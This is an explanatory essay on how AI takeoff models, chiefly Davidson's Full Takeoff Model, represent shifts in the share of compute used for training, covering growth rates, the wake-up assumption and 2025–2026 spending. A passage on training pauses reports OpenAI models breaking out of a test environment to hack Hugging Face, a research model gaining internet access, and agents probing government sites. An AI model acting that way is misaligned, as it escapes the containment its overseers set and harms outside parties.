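# How AI takeoff models represent sudden shifts in the share of compute devoted to AI

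## The shares of compute that takeoff models track

Takeoff models calculate how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) could go from doing a modest part of the world's intellectual work to doing all of it. Most of them are based on computing power, or compute, because training with more of it has been one of the main ways to make AI more capable. A training run, the long calculation in which an AI system learns from data, can grow because factories make more and better chips or because developers give it a larger share of the chips that already exist. If developers suddenly put ten times more of the world's existing chips into one training run, AI could become much more capable even if no one made any new chips.

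A takeoff model needs an assumption about what share of the world's chips is used for AI training and how that share changes. This assumption can greatly affect the predicted speed of takeoff, because chip factories take years to build, while a company can reassign chips it already controls much sooner.

### Effective compute and the largest training run

Forecasters count compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and large training runs need so many that it is easier to talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A raw count doesn't reflect that better algorithms get more out of each operation. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), therefore uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms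 that use it. If 2025 algorithms get as much from one FLOP as 2020 algorithms got from ten, each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. This measure treats every algorithmic advance as if it were extra hardware. It also leaves out data, an omission Davidson lists among the framework's limitations.

In the same framework, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their work within a year. There must also be enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as the work needs. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect only one or two isolated successes such as self-driving cars, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,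 by contrast, takeoff starts at human-level AI, which is roughly where Davidson's takeoff ends.

What AI can do at any moment depends, in this framework, on the effective compute in the largest single training run so far. A thousand small runs do not add up to a large one. Three factors give the size of the largest run:

> effective compute in the largest run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

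Suppose, with invented round numbers, that algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP and a developer spends $1 billion. The run then contains 10 × 10^18 × 10^9 = 10^28 effective FLOP. Davidson splits the spending once more:

> dollars spent on the run = dollars spent on compute worldwide × training share

The training share is the fraction of the world's yearly compute capacity used in the largest AI training run. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on compute, a $1 billion run has a training share of 0.1%. Raising the share to 1% makes the run ten times larger, at 10^29 effective FLOP, with the same factories, chips and algorithms.

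The dollar spending in these formulas can rise without any extra computing, because chip prices go up when demand surges. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* avoids this problem by reading "dollars worldwide" as something like the number of chips in the world, and "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip, which leaves out price rises. Company budgets do include them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A training share calculated from company budgets will mistakenly include some of that price rise.

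### Five shares that are easy to mix up

People use phrases like "the share of compute devoted to AI" for at least five different fractions, and a statement that is true of one can be badly wrong about another.

When the share of world output spent on compute rises, the supply of computing power takes time to follow, because chips have to be made and data centres built. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

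The share of all chips used for AI depends heavily on which chips are counted. Drew Lohn of the think tank CSET estimated the world's computing capacity for the *Takeoff speeds report*, and the total was about ten times larger when it included the ordinary processors in phones and similar devices than when it counted only separate graphics chips (GPUs). Including those processors can therefore make the same training run's share ten times smaller. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, leaves them out and counts only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. One can also measure AI's share of chip production, which was tiny until recently. Dean estimates that in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of two advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them.

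Another share is the portion of AI compute held by one developer. This compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which express different AI chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8.5% of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold by then. But Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, which raises OpenAI's share to between 11% and 14%.

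It also matters whether "held" means owned or used. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI guesses that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used slightly less than half of that. When customers reach a model through another company's cloud service, the model's developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An estimate of how much compute a developer could suddenly move into training should exclude such chips.

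Each developer's compute is further split between training, experiments and inference, which means running a trained model for customers or for the developer's own work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, show that dividing compute into just training and inference is too simple. Before the run that produces a named model, a company also uses compute for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, so the $3 billion should not be read as the cost of one large run.

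A developer can change this split without renting more compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that leading developers might change it to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total stock of chips grew more slowly.

The training share is what remains after all these divisions. Suppose a developer has 12% of the world's AI compute and gives a quarter of it to one run for half a year. The run uses 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.5% of a year's AI compute, and a smaller share of all compute. If the developer's holding grows to 30% of the world total and all of it goes to the run for half a year, the run's share of AI compute rises tenfold to 15%. None of that increase comes from growth in the number of chips in the world. Dean calculates the compute used in future training runs in much the same way, multiplying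 the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share of it and the fraction of that company's compute that goes to training.

Even if measured perfectly, the training share would leave out the compute used to run models (inference), which can also improve AI performance. With more inference compute, a model can try many answers and keep the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which making 100 attempts at each mathematics problem helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. Chips moved from training to inference are therefore not lost to AI progress, although they count as lost in the basic identity.

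Takeoff models differ in which of these shares they allow to change. In Bio Anchors, the earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra on which Davidson built, spending on the largest run climbs quickly until it reaches a fixed share of US output, so the output share and the training share move together. Davidson separates them in the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI progress and the world economy in which both can rise. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation also divides the world's compute between producing goods and services, hardware research and software research, somewhat as a developer divides its own compute. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, represents investment and therefore the output share. Ryan Greenblatt explains in a review that revenue from AI automation in GATE pays for more chip factories. Dean changes the leading developer's share and its internal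 split while the stock of AI chips also grows.

### A jump, faster growth or an S-curve

Saying that a share "shifts suddenly" still leaves open what the shift looks like. Suppose that the training share starts low and that a model allows it to go no higher than 20%, its ceiling. Here are three ways of getting there, in per cent:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
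| Jump in level | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Change in growth rate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| S-shaped rise | 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19.3 |

With a jump in level, the share moves at once from one value to another. This adds an OOM to the largest run's effective compute between year 2 and year 3, and the share contributes nothing before or after. With a change in growth rate, the share rises continuously. Its growth changes abruptly in year 2, from none to a doubling every year, and ends when the share reaches its ceiling. The S-shaped series has no abrupt change. Its share grows 2.8-fold in the first year, then 2.5-fold, then 2-fold, and is barely growing by the last year.

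All three shares must eventually level off, because none can exceed 100%. Epoch AI illustrates this with Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent developers. If together they held 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grew a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's chip supply.

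Nvidia's sales of AI chips come close to a jump in level. They rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then, according to Epoch AI, settled to growth of around 70% a year. But sales are a yearly flow, and the world's total stock of chips responds more slowly. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes this lag, in which chip production starts to grow faster and the total stock takes a while to grow at the new rate.

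Chips already in a data centre can change hands without that lag. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its competitor xAI. On Epoch AI's median estimate, that is about a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal by itself added nothing to the world total. A jump is therefore a much more natural assumption for a developer's share, or for the training share, than for the number of chips in existence.

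In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson chose a change in growth rate rather than a one-time jump. The change begins at a "wake-up", when investors and governments grasp AI's potential. The model treats spending on hardware research the same way, but Davidson worries in the *Takeoff speeds report* that this is too conservative, since a jump would bring better chips sooner. The two may be hard to tell apart in yearly data, where a share that grows tenfold over six months looks like a jump.

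### Instantaneous growth rates

Davidson gives all growth rates as instantaneous rates. A quantity with an instantaneous growth rate g grows by a factor of e^(g × t) in t years, where e is about 2.718, whereas an ordinary annual percentage would give (1 + g)^t. The difference is small at low rates, since 10% instantaneous comes to 10.5% a year, but large at the rates common in takeoff models. An instantaneous rate of 110% means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year. A reader who takes 110% for an ordinary annual percentage will calculate a factor of 2.1, which is about what an instantaneous rate of 75% gives.

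Instantaneous growth rates are useful because the rates of quantities that multiply together can simply be added. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending on the largest run grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. Ordinary annual percentages would have to be multiplied instead, as 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4, which is about 2.5. In the same example, a stronger AI needs a million times more effective compute than a weaker one, a distance that Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so crossing the gap at 110% growth takes 13.8 / 1.1, or about 12.6 years.

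Dividing an instantaneous rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, gives OOMs per year. At 110%, a quantity gains 0.48 OOMs a year and takes about two years to grow tenfold, while at 75% it gains 0.33 and takes about three. A jump in level has no such rate, so a modeller has to add its OOMs separately, at the date of the jump.

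## The Full Takeoff Model: a flat share, a trigger, then fast growth

In the Full Takeoff Model, the training share rises through the 2020s, stays flat from about 2030, starts growing quickly at wake-up and stops at 10%. Davidson estimated most of the numbers in 2022, before the boom in AI spending, and published them in June 2023. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls the investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and thinks they should be given to one significant figure instead of two. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where users can change the values and see how the forecast changes.

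### The path from 0.01% to 10%

The largest publicly known training run in July 2022 was for PaLM, a Google language model, and took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Lohn estimates that all the world's discrete GPUs could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year of continuous use. PaLM's training therefore used about 0.01% of that total.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expected spending on the largest run to grow 400-fold by 2030, from about $10 million to about $4 billion, while spending on graphics chips grew only fivefold. The share would rise 80-fold (400 / 5), to about 0.8%. An 80-fold rise over eight years corresponds to an instantaneous growth rate of 55% a year, and the interactive model's default for these years is 54.75%.

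From 2030 until wake-up, the share doesn't change, so the largest training run grows only as fast as the world's computing capacity.

Davidson introduces the flat stretch with the words "for now" and gives no evidence for it, but it matters a lot. If the share kept growing at 55% after 2030, it would go from 0.8% to 10% in about four and a half years, and a wake-up in 2035 would have no growth left to speed up. Because the share stays flat, it can still grow by about one OOM after wake-up, however late wake-up comes.

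Wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which is Davidson's best guess for the threshold. The simulation determines the date instead of taking it as an input. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, converts that into the percentage of tasks AI can perform, and then works out how much hardware, software and spending grow before the next step. In the best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36. Takeoff begins at the 20% level, after wake-up, so the share is already climbing by then and may have done some of its growing.

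Investors in the model behave the same whether AI can automate 1% or 5% of tasks, then change their behaviour all at once at 6%. Davidson thought the extra money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors attracted by impressive demonstrations, but the model includes neither process. Davidson estimated the overall growth of investment directly and describes the assumptions about how it changes at wake-up as "hacky".

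The share stops growing when the largest run uses 10% of the FLOP that the world's chips could perform in a year. A developer could reach this ceiling by using 30% of the world's compute for four months. After that, the largest run can grow only through more chips, better chips and better algorithms.

### The path as an equation

Davidson describes these rules in words. Let s(t) be the training share in year t, w the date of wake-up and g the growth rate after it. The rules then come to:

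> From 2022 to 2030: s(t) = 0.01% × e^(0.55 × (t − 2022))
>
> From 2030 to wake-up: s(t) = s(2030), or about 0.8%
>
> After wake-up: s(t) = s(w) × e^(g × (t − w)), or 10% if that is smaller

The first line is a smooth curve between Davidson's estimates for 2022 and 2030. If wake-up comes before 2030, there is no flat stretch, and the last line starts from the share at that moment. The share can then grow more before it reaches the ceiling. In 2026, for example, it is 0.09% on this path, about two OOMs below the ceiling.

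Suppose that wake-up comes at the start of 2034, a date picked only for illustration. The share, in per cent, then depends on the growth rate as follows:

| Start of year | 2022 | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 | 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at 110% after wake-up | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Growth at 75% after wake-up | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 10 |

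As with the effective FLOP gap, the time the share takes to grow is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it grows, divided by the growth rate. Growing from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of 100, takes 4.6 / 1.1 = 4.2 years at 110% a year. The next table repeats the calculation for four growth rates that appear in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson thought it conceivable that the share would grow as slowly as 55% a year or as fast as 450%.

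| Growth rate | Growth in one year | Years from 0.1% to 10% | Years from 0.8% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.7-fold | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 2.1-fold | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 110% | 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 450% | 90-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Both starting points have some basis in Davidson's numbers. The 0.8% figure counts only separate graphics chips, as the model does in its median case. Including ordinary processors lowers the 2030 share to roughly 0.1%, which can add about two years to the climb at 110%.

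The slowest rate, 55%, is how fast the share was already growing in the 2020s. At that rate, wake-up only restarts the earlier trend, and a wake-up before 2030 would not affect the share at all. At 450%, the share grows by almost two OOMs in a year. Davidson imagines a single buyer securing most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and using it for a run 100 times larger than any before.

### Two growth rates for the same share

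Davidson gives inconsistent figures for the share's central growth rate. In the main discussion in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the share grows by an OOM about every two years, which Davidson converts to about 110%. The recap of that discussion gives about 75%, and adds it to 22% growth in worldwide spending on compute to get 97% for spending on the largest run. In the shorter summary, Davidson writes that the share grows "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)". But tripling each year requires an instantaneous rate of 110%, and a rate of 72% would only double the share.

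Someone may have mistaken 110% for an ordinary annual percentage and converted it into an instantaneous rate, which gives 74%, close to the 72% and 75% in the texts. If this guess is right, 110% was the intended figure.

The two rates also seem to be used in different calculations. Before the full simulation, Davidson makes a simple estimate without any automation by AI. In this estimate, effective compute in the largest run first grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year, then by about 0.4 once the share has reached its ceiling. Growth in the share must account for most of the difference of 0.3 OOMs a year, which is equivalent to an instantaneous rate of 69%. This fits 72% or 75%, but not 110%, which would contribute almost 0.5 OOMs a year. The interactive model, however, defaults to 110%.

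So the simple estimate and the simulation appear to use different growth rates for the same process. Growing by two OOMs takes about two years longer at 75% than at 110%. The gap between these rates is small compared with the range from 55% to 450%, but someone who checks the simulation by hand using the summary's rate will get the wrong answer.

### What else changes at wake-up

Wake-up also changes how quickly other inputs to AI progress grow. The table gives instantaneous growth rates from before any contribution by AI itself.

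| Input | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | 0% (from 2030) | 110%, or 72% to 75% | 10% of a year's global FLOP |
| Worldwide spending on compute | about 20% | about 22% | 10% of world output |
| Labour and capital for hardware research | about 4% | about 17% | 1% or 3% of world output |
| Labour for software research | about 20% | about 25% | no figure |
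| Share of compute for AI that does software research | no figure | rises quickly | about 20% of global compute |

Growth in worldwide spending on compute barely speeds up. The 20% growth rate in the table corresponds to fivefold growth between 2022 and 2030, and the 22% is Davidson's central guess for the years after wake-up, within a likely range of 10% to 40%. Davidson expects there to be plenty of money by then. The *Takeoff speeds report* instead treats the speed at which the world can design and manufacture chips as the limit on the total. Davidson also ties spending growth to economic growth, so if AI raises the growth of world output from 3% to 7%, the growth of spending on the largest run rises by the same four percentage points.

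The stated limits on spending are slightly inconsistent. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, worldwide spending on compute grows until it reaches 10% of world output, but the next sentence reads "Why 30%?", and a footnote also uses 30%. The lower figure matches the summary, where spending on the largest run can reach about 1% of world output, since 10% of 10% is 1%. The limit on hardware research is 3% of world output in the long report and 1% in the summary. These discrepancies may not affect the results much, since Davidson notes that simulations usually reach AI that can do all cognitive tasks before compute takes up 10% of world output.

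Software research changes modestly, because the number of people in the field was already growing by about 20% a year. The compute for AI systems that do this research could matter more. Once AI can perform some research tasks, how much it gets done depends on how many copies the available chips can run. Davidson assumes that the share of global compute used to run these copies rises quickly after wake-up to a cap of about 20%, twice the cap on the training share. The model separately treats the compute researchers need for experiments as the software counterpart of laboratory equipment, and a shortage of it can slow software progress.

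Growth rises from roughly 68% a year before wake-up to about 186% on the first day after it, or from 0.3 to 0.8 OOMs a year. Before wake-up, the share contributes nothing, spending on compute contributes 20%, and FLOP per dollar contributes about 23%, which is a doubling every three years. Algorithmic efficiency contributes 25%, because Davidson estimates that each doubling of accumulated research effort doubles efficiency 1.25 times. Just after wake-up, the share contributes 110%, spending 22% and algorithms up to 31%, while FLOP per dollar stays at 23%.

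The rising training share accounts for 110 of the extra 118 percentage points. At the lower growth rate of 75%, it still accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase. So in its first years, wake-up in this model is almost entirely a shift in how the world uses its chips. When the share reaches its ceiling, growth falls back to about 76%, plus whatever faster hardware progress and AI's own research have added by then.

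These are central values, and Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with values drawn at random. In these draws, fast investment growth in one area makes fast growth in the others more likely, so a simulation with a rapidly rising training share will often have rapidly rising research budgets too. Every parameter has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, but descriptions of how these are used differ. In the notes to the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, they are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so one draw in 20 should be more extreme than the aggressive value. Davidson describes taking half the draws from between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half from between the best guess and the aggressive value. No draw can then fall outside the conservative and aggressive values, which excludes the most abrupt shifts.

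### Faster growth without a jump

None of these inputs jumps at wake-up. At a 110% growth rate, the training share is only 10% higher one month later, whereas a jump in level could have multiplied it by ten overnight. The path can still be steep. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

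For the training share, leaving out the jump causes a delay of at most a few years, since growth at 110% covers an order of magnitude in about two. For hardware research the delay can be much longer, because chip quality in the model depends on all the research money spent so far, and a higher growth rate takes a long time to make a difference to that total.

Suppose yearly spending on hardware research has grown at 5% for a long time. The accumulated total is then 1 / 0.05 = 20 times the current year's spending, and it also grows at 5%. If yearly spending now starts to grow at 17%, the total's growth rate barely changes in the first few months, because spending is still almost the same as before. Davidson calculates that the total's growth rate will take about eight years to reach 10%.

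A one-time doubling of the yearly budget would have this effect immediately, because two years' worth of the old spending would now go into the total each year, and 2 / 20 is 10%. Davidson estimates that each doubling of the total brings 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The growth rate of FLOP per dollar would therefore rise from 26% to 52%, and FLOP per dollar would double every 16 months instead of every 32. This calculation overstates the effect, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling a year's spending less than doubles that year's progress. The model includes a penalty for this.

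In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson worries that the model is too conservative without such a jump, but he is more hesitant in the summary. In the summary, he finds it plausible that hardware research spending will more than double in a quick one-off rise, but is not sure that the field could use so much money productively. The forecast is about quality-adjusted research effort, and a budget can double in a year much more easily than the number of good chip designers.

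### One stock for all chips

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses a single quantity for effective compute, with no separate stocks for AI chips and other chips. The training share can therefore rise for two different reasons. A developer may acquire more of the existing AI chips, or factories may switch from making phone and laptop processors to making AI chips. Switching production takes much longer, but the model uses one growth rate for both.

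This matters most when the count includes every processor. Separate graphics chips provide only about a tenth of that capacity, so a training run at the 10% ceiling would need as much compute as all of them could deliver running nonstop for a year. Unless developers can train on phone processors, they could use the extra order of magnitude of room for growth only after factories had switched much of their production to AI chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the difficulty of this switch a big uncertainty and guesses that it would be easier for graphics chips than for ordinary processors.

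Hardware research has the same problem. The model starts from about $80 billion of research spending in 2022, which covers the whole semiconductor industry. Spending on AI chip research was much smaller, perhaps a few billion dollars, and had probably been growing faster. A model of that narrower field would have more room for spending to grow after wake-up. Davidson thinks the narrower field matters more in the short run, when engineers can adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI, and the whole industry matters more in the long run, when progress depends on entirely new kinds of computing. The model may therefore underestimate hardware progress in the first years and overestimate it later.

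## What would trigger a shift, and whether it has already happened

In the Full Takeoff Model, investors and governments shift more compute to AI when it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Nobody can measure that percentage directly, so real investors would have to react to something they can see, such as an impressive demonstration, a company's revenue or a rival's progress, and these could come years apart. Some events could instead make developers train less.

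### What could make investors act

The 6% threshold corresponds to work worth about $3 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour. Davidson uses the same calculation to value 20% automation at about $10 trillion. When he published the report, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Automating 1% of tasks would have been worth about $500 billion, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1%.

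A demonstration can impress investors long before AI reaches the threshold, because it only has to suggest what later systems might do. Revenue tends to come later, because customers first have to reorganise their work around the AI and competition between developers may keep prices low. So if two models assume identical technical progress, wake-up will probably happen later in the one that ties it to revenue than in the one that ties it to demonstrations.

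Companies may also act because a rival is ahead, even if their view of AI hasn't changed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A developer that holds this view has a reason to enlarge its training runs whenever a competitor does.

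A government could fund AI development without expecting a profit. Davidson based the growth rates after wake-up partly on wartime munitions production and on American defence and space research after the Second World War. In both cases, governments decided how much to spend. A government could also reserve existing chips for a national project, which would make the training share jump immediately.

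### Events that make developers train less

In the model, wake-up happens once and never reverses, but in practice the reasons for shifting compute into training can weaken. Investors may cut their spending if AI automates the easy tasks and then stalls, for example because developers run out of good data for the harder ones. Safety problems can have a similar effect, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 because of them.

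In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for its results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

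The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company paused only internal development, so ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one.

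Eleven days is about 3% of a year, or 6% of a six-month training run. If OpenAI had resumed the run, the pause would hardly have affected a yearly measure of the training share. Abandoning the run could cause a much longer delay, since the new one has to repeat the computing already done. Even then, AI capability in the Full Takeoff Model wouldn't fall, because it depends on the largest run so far. It would stay level until OpenAI or a competitor completed a larger run.

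The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the July incident may have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that it requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If a whole training run needed that much monitoring, a fixed number of chips could do only about 83% (1 / 1.2) as much training as before. The real loss should be smaller, because the estimate applies only to inference and the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

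Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports for the Associated Press that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. When only one company pauses, its rivals can use the time to catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore calls for leading developers to act together, with governments changing their incentives and helping to monitor them. If they managed this, the world's largest training run could stop growing for much longer than eleven days.

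### The argument over a single date

Davidson's case for a wake-up starts from the gap between what AI could earn and what people were investing in it. He thought AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output before it could do all cognitive tasks, while investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions. With a gap that large, a small change in belief can justify a large change in spending. A 1% chance of AI worth $10 trillion a year has an expected value of $100 billion a year, although no single company could hope to collect all of it.

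Many investors may well change their minds at the same time, because they see the same demonstrations and watch each other's spending for signs of what others believe. Races between companies make this more likely, because waiting becomes riskier for each company as its competitors expand.

It would be a mistake to read too much into the gap alone, though.

The same gap existed in 2022, when investors were spending little, and it would be almost as wide at 3% automation as at 6%. The gap explains why investment should rise, but not why the rise should begin only at a particular threshold.

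People also learn about AI at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five equal groups of investors each triple their spending every year once they learn about AI. The table shows their total spending if each group starts with one unit.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups wake up in year 0 | 5 | 15 | 45 | 135 | 405 | 1,215 |
| One group wakes up each year | 5 | 7 | 15 | 41 | 121 | 363 |

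When the groups wake up one by one, annual growth in total spending rises gradually, from 1.4-fold in the first year to threefold in the last, so no single date stands out. The total still ends up only about a year behind where it would be if all the groups had woken up at once, because those that woke up first soon account for most of the spending.

The training share may be even less sensitive to these differences, since it depends on a single training run. One convinced developer is enough to raise it, provided it can find the chips and the money. In the example, the first group's spending triples every year from the start, whatever the others do.

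Finding the money could be the harder part. Davidson told a reader that a significant weakness of the report is that it doesn't model companies' incentives to invest. He wrote that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create, and be unable to raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion even after many investors had recognized AI's potential. Even the richest companies have limited budgets. By October 2026, the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

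In 2023, Scott Alexander thought the single date for wake-up was a convenience, and that wake-up was really a gradual process that had already started and would intensify. He read the model as putting wake-up around 2034, which seemed much too late to him. But he wasn't sure it had happened yet, because AI funding hadn't come close to the wartime scale of Davidson's comparisons.

This seems right as a description of investors, and the five groups show why a single date is often good enough for a model anyway. The simplification does more harm when the date depends on a doubtful rule.

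### When harder automation brings wake-up forward

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 effective FLOP and left the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32. Wake-up then came about two and a half years earlier. The model makes the easy tasks easier when the hardest ones turn out to be harder than expected, which it shouldn't do.

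The cause is how the code sets the requirements for automation. The user chooses the requirement for full automation and the effective FLOP gap, and the code calculates all the other requirements from these two numbers. If the gap is G orders of magnitude (OOMs), automating 20% of tasks takes G OOMs less than full automation, 10% takes 8.5/7 × G OOMs less, and 5% takes 9.5/7 × G OOMs less. The code interpolates between these points on a logarithmic scale.

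The 6% level therefore lies about 1.33 × G below full automation, or 0.33 × G below the 20% level. If the 20% level stays fixed, each OOM added to the gap G lowers the wake-up requirement by a third of an OOM. The critic widened the gap from four OOMs to seven, which lowered the effective compute needed for wake-up by one OOM.

The next table applies the same formula at other levels. The requirements are powers of ten, so 30.7 means 10^30.7 effective FLOP.

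| Tasks AI can automate | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 7 OOMs | Change in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | −1.1 |
| 6% | 30.7 | 29.7 | −1.0 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 | +1.3 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 | +3.0 |

The problem affects investment through the 6% rule, but the rule doesn't cause it. With a threshold of 10%, wake-up would still come earlier, though by less. At 20%, the requirement wouldn't change, and at 50% it would rise. When the critic kept the 6% rule but rewrote the curve so that the requirements below 20% depended only on the 20% level, the wake-up date stopped moving.

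The original curve also gives an odd result in the opposite direction when the gap shrinks. Suppose a new technique makes it possible to go from 20% automation to full automation with almost no extra compute. Every level of automation, including 6%, then needs about 10^32 effective FLOP, and wake-up comes three years later than before. In the critic's version, the date of wake-up doesn't change.

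Davidson linked the two halves of the curve because, if the tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, the ones below probably are too. That is plausible as a general tendency, but it is a weak reason to move wake-up by years. He also chose the curve partly for convenience. He expected the distance from 1% to 20% automation to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but in the code even the distance from 0% to 20% is only half the distance from 20% to 100%.

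The model's wake-up date is therefore a poor guide to when investors will act. Users could instead enter a date based on actual spending.

### Spending since 2022

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026, their plans for the year had grown a little further. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives these figures:

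| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to $740 billion |

An increase from $410 billion to $740 billion in one year is growth of 80%, or an instantaneous rate of 59%. That is well above the 10% to 40% growth that Davidson thought likely for worldwide spending on compute after wake-up, and it comes eight years before 2034.

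The comparison isn't quite fair, because capital spending includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Four of the most eager buyers can also increase their spending much faster than the world as a whole, especially if they buy chips that others would have bought. Higher prices may also explain part of the increase. But even if worldwide spending grew half as fast, its growth would be near the top of Davidson's range.

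The level of spending is less clear-cut. Davidson imagined that investment after wake-up would grow as quickly as possible until it reached trillions of dollars a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending on all AI chips and data centres in 2026 is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is still short of that level but far above the tens of billions he started from.

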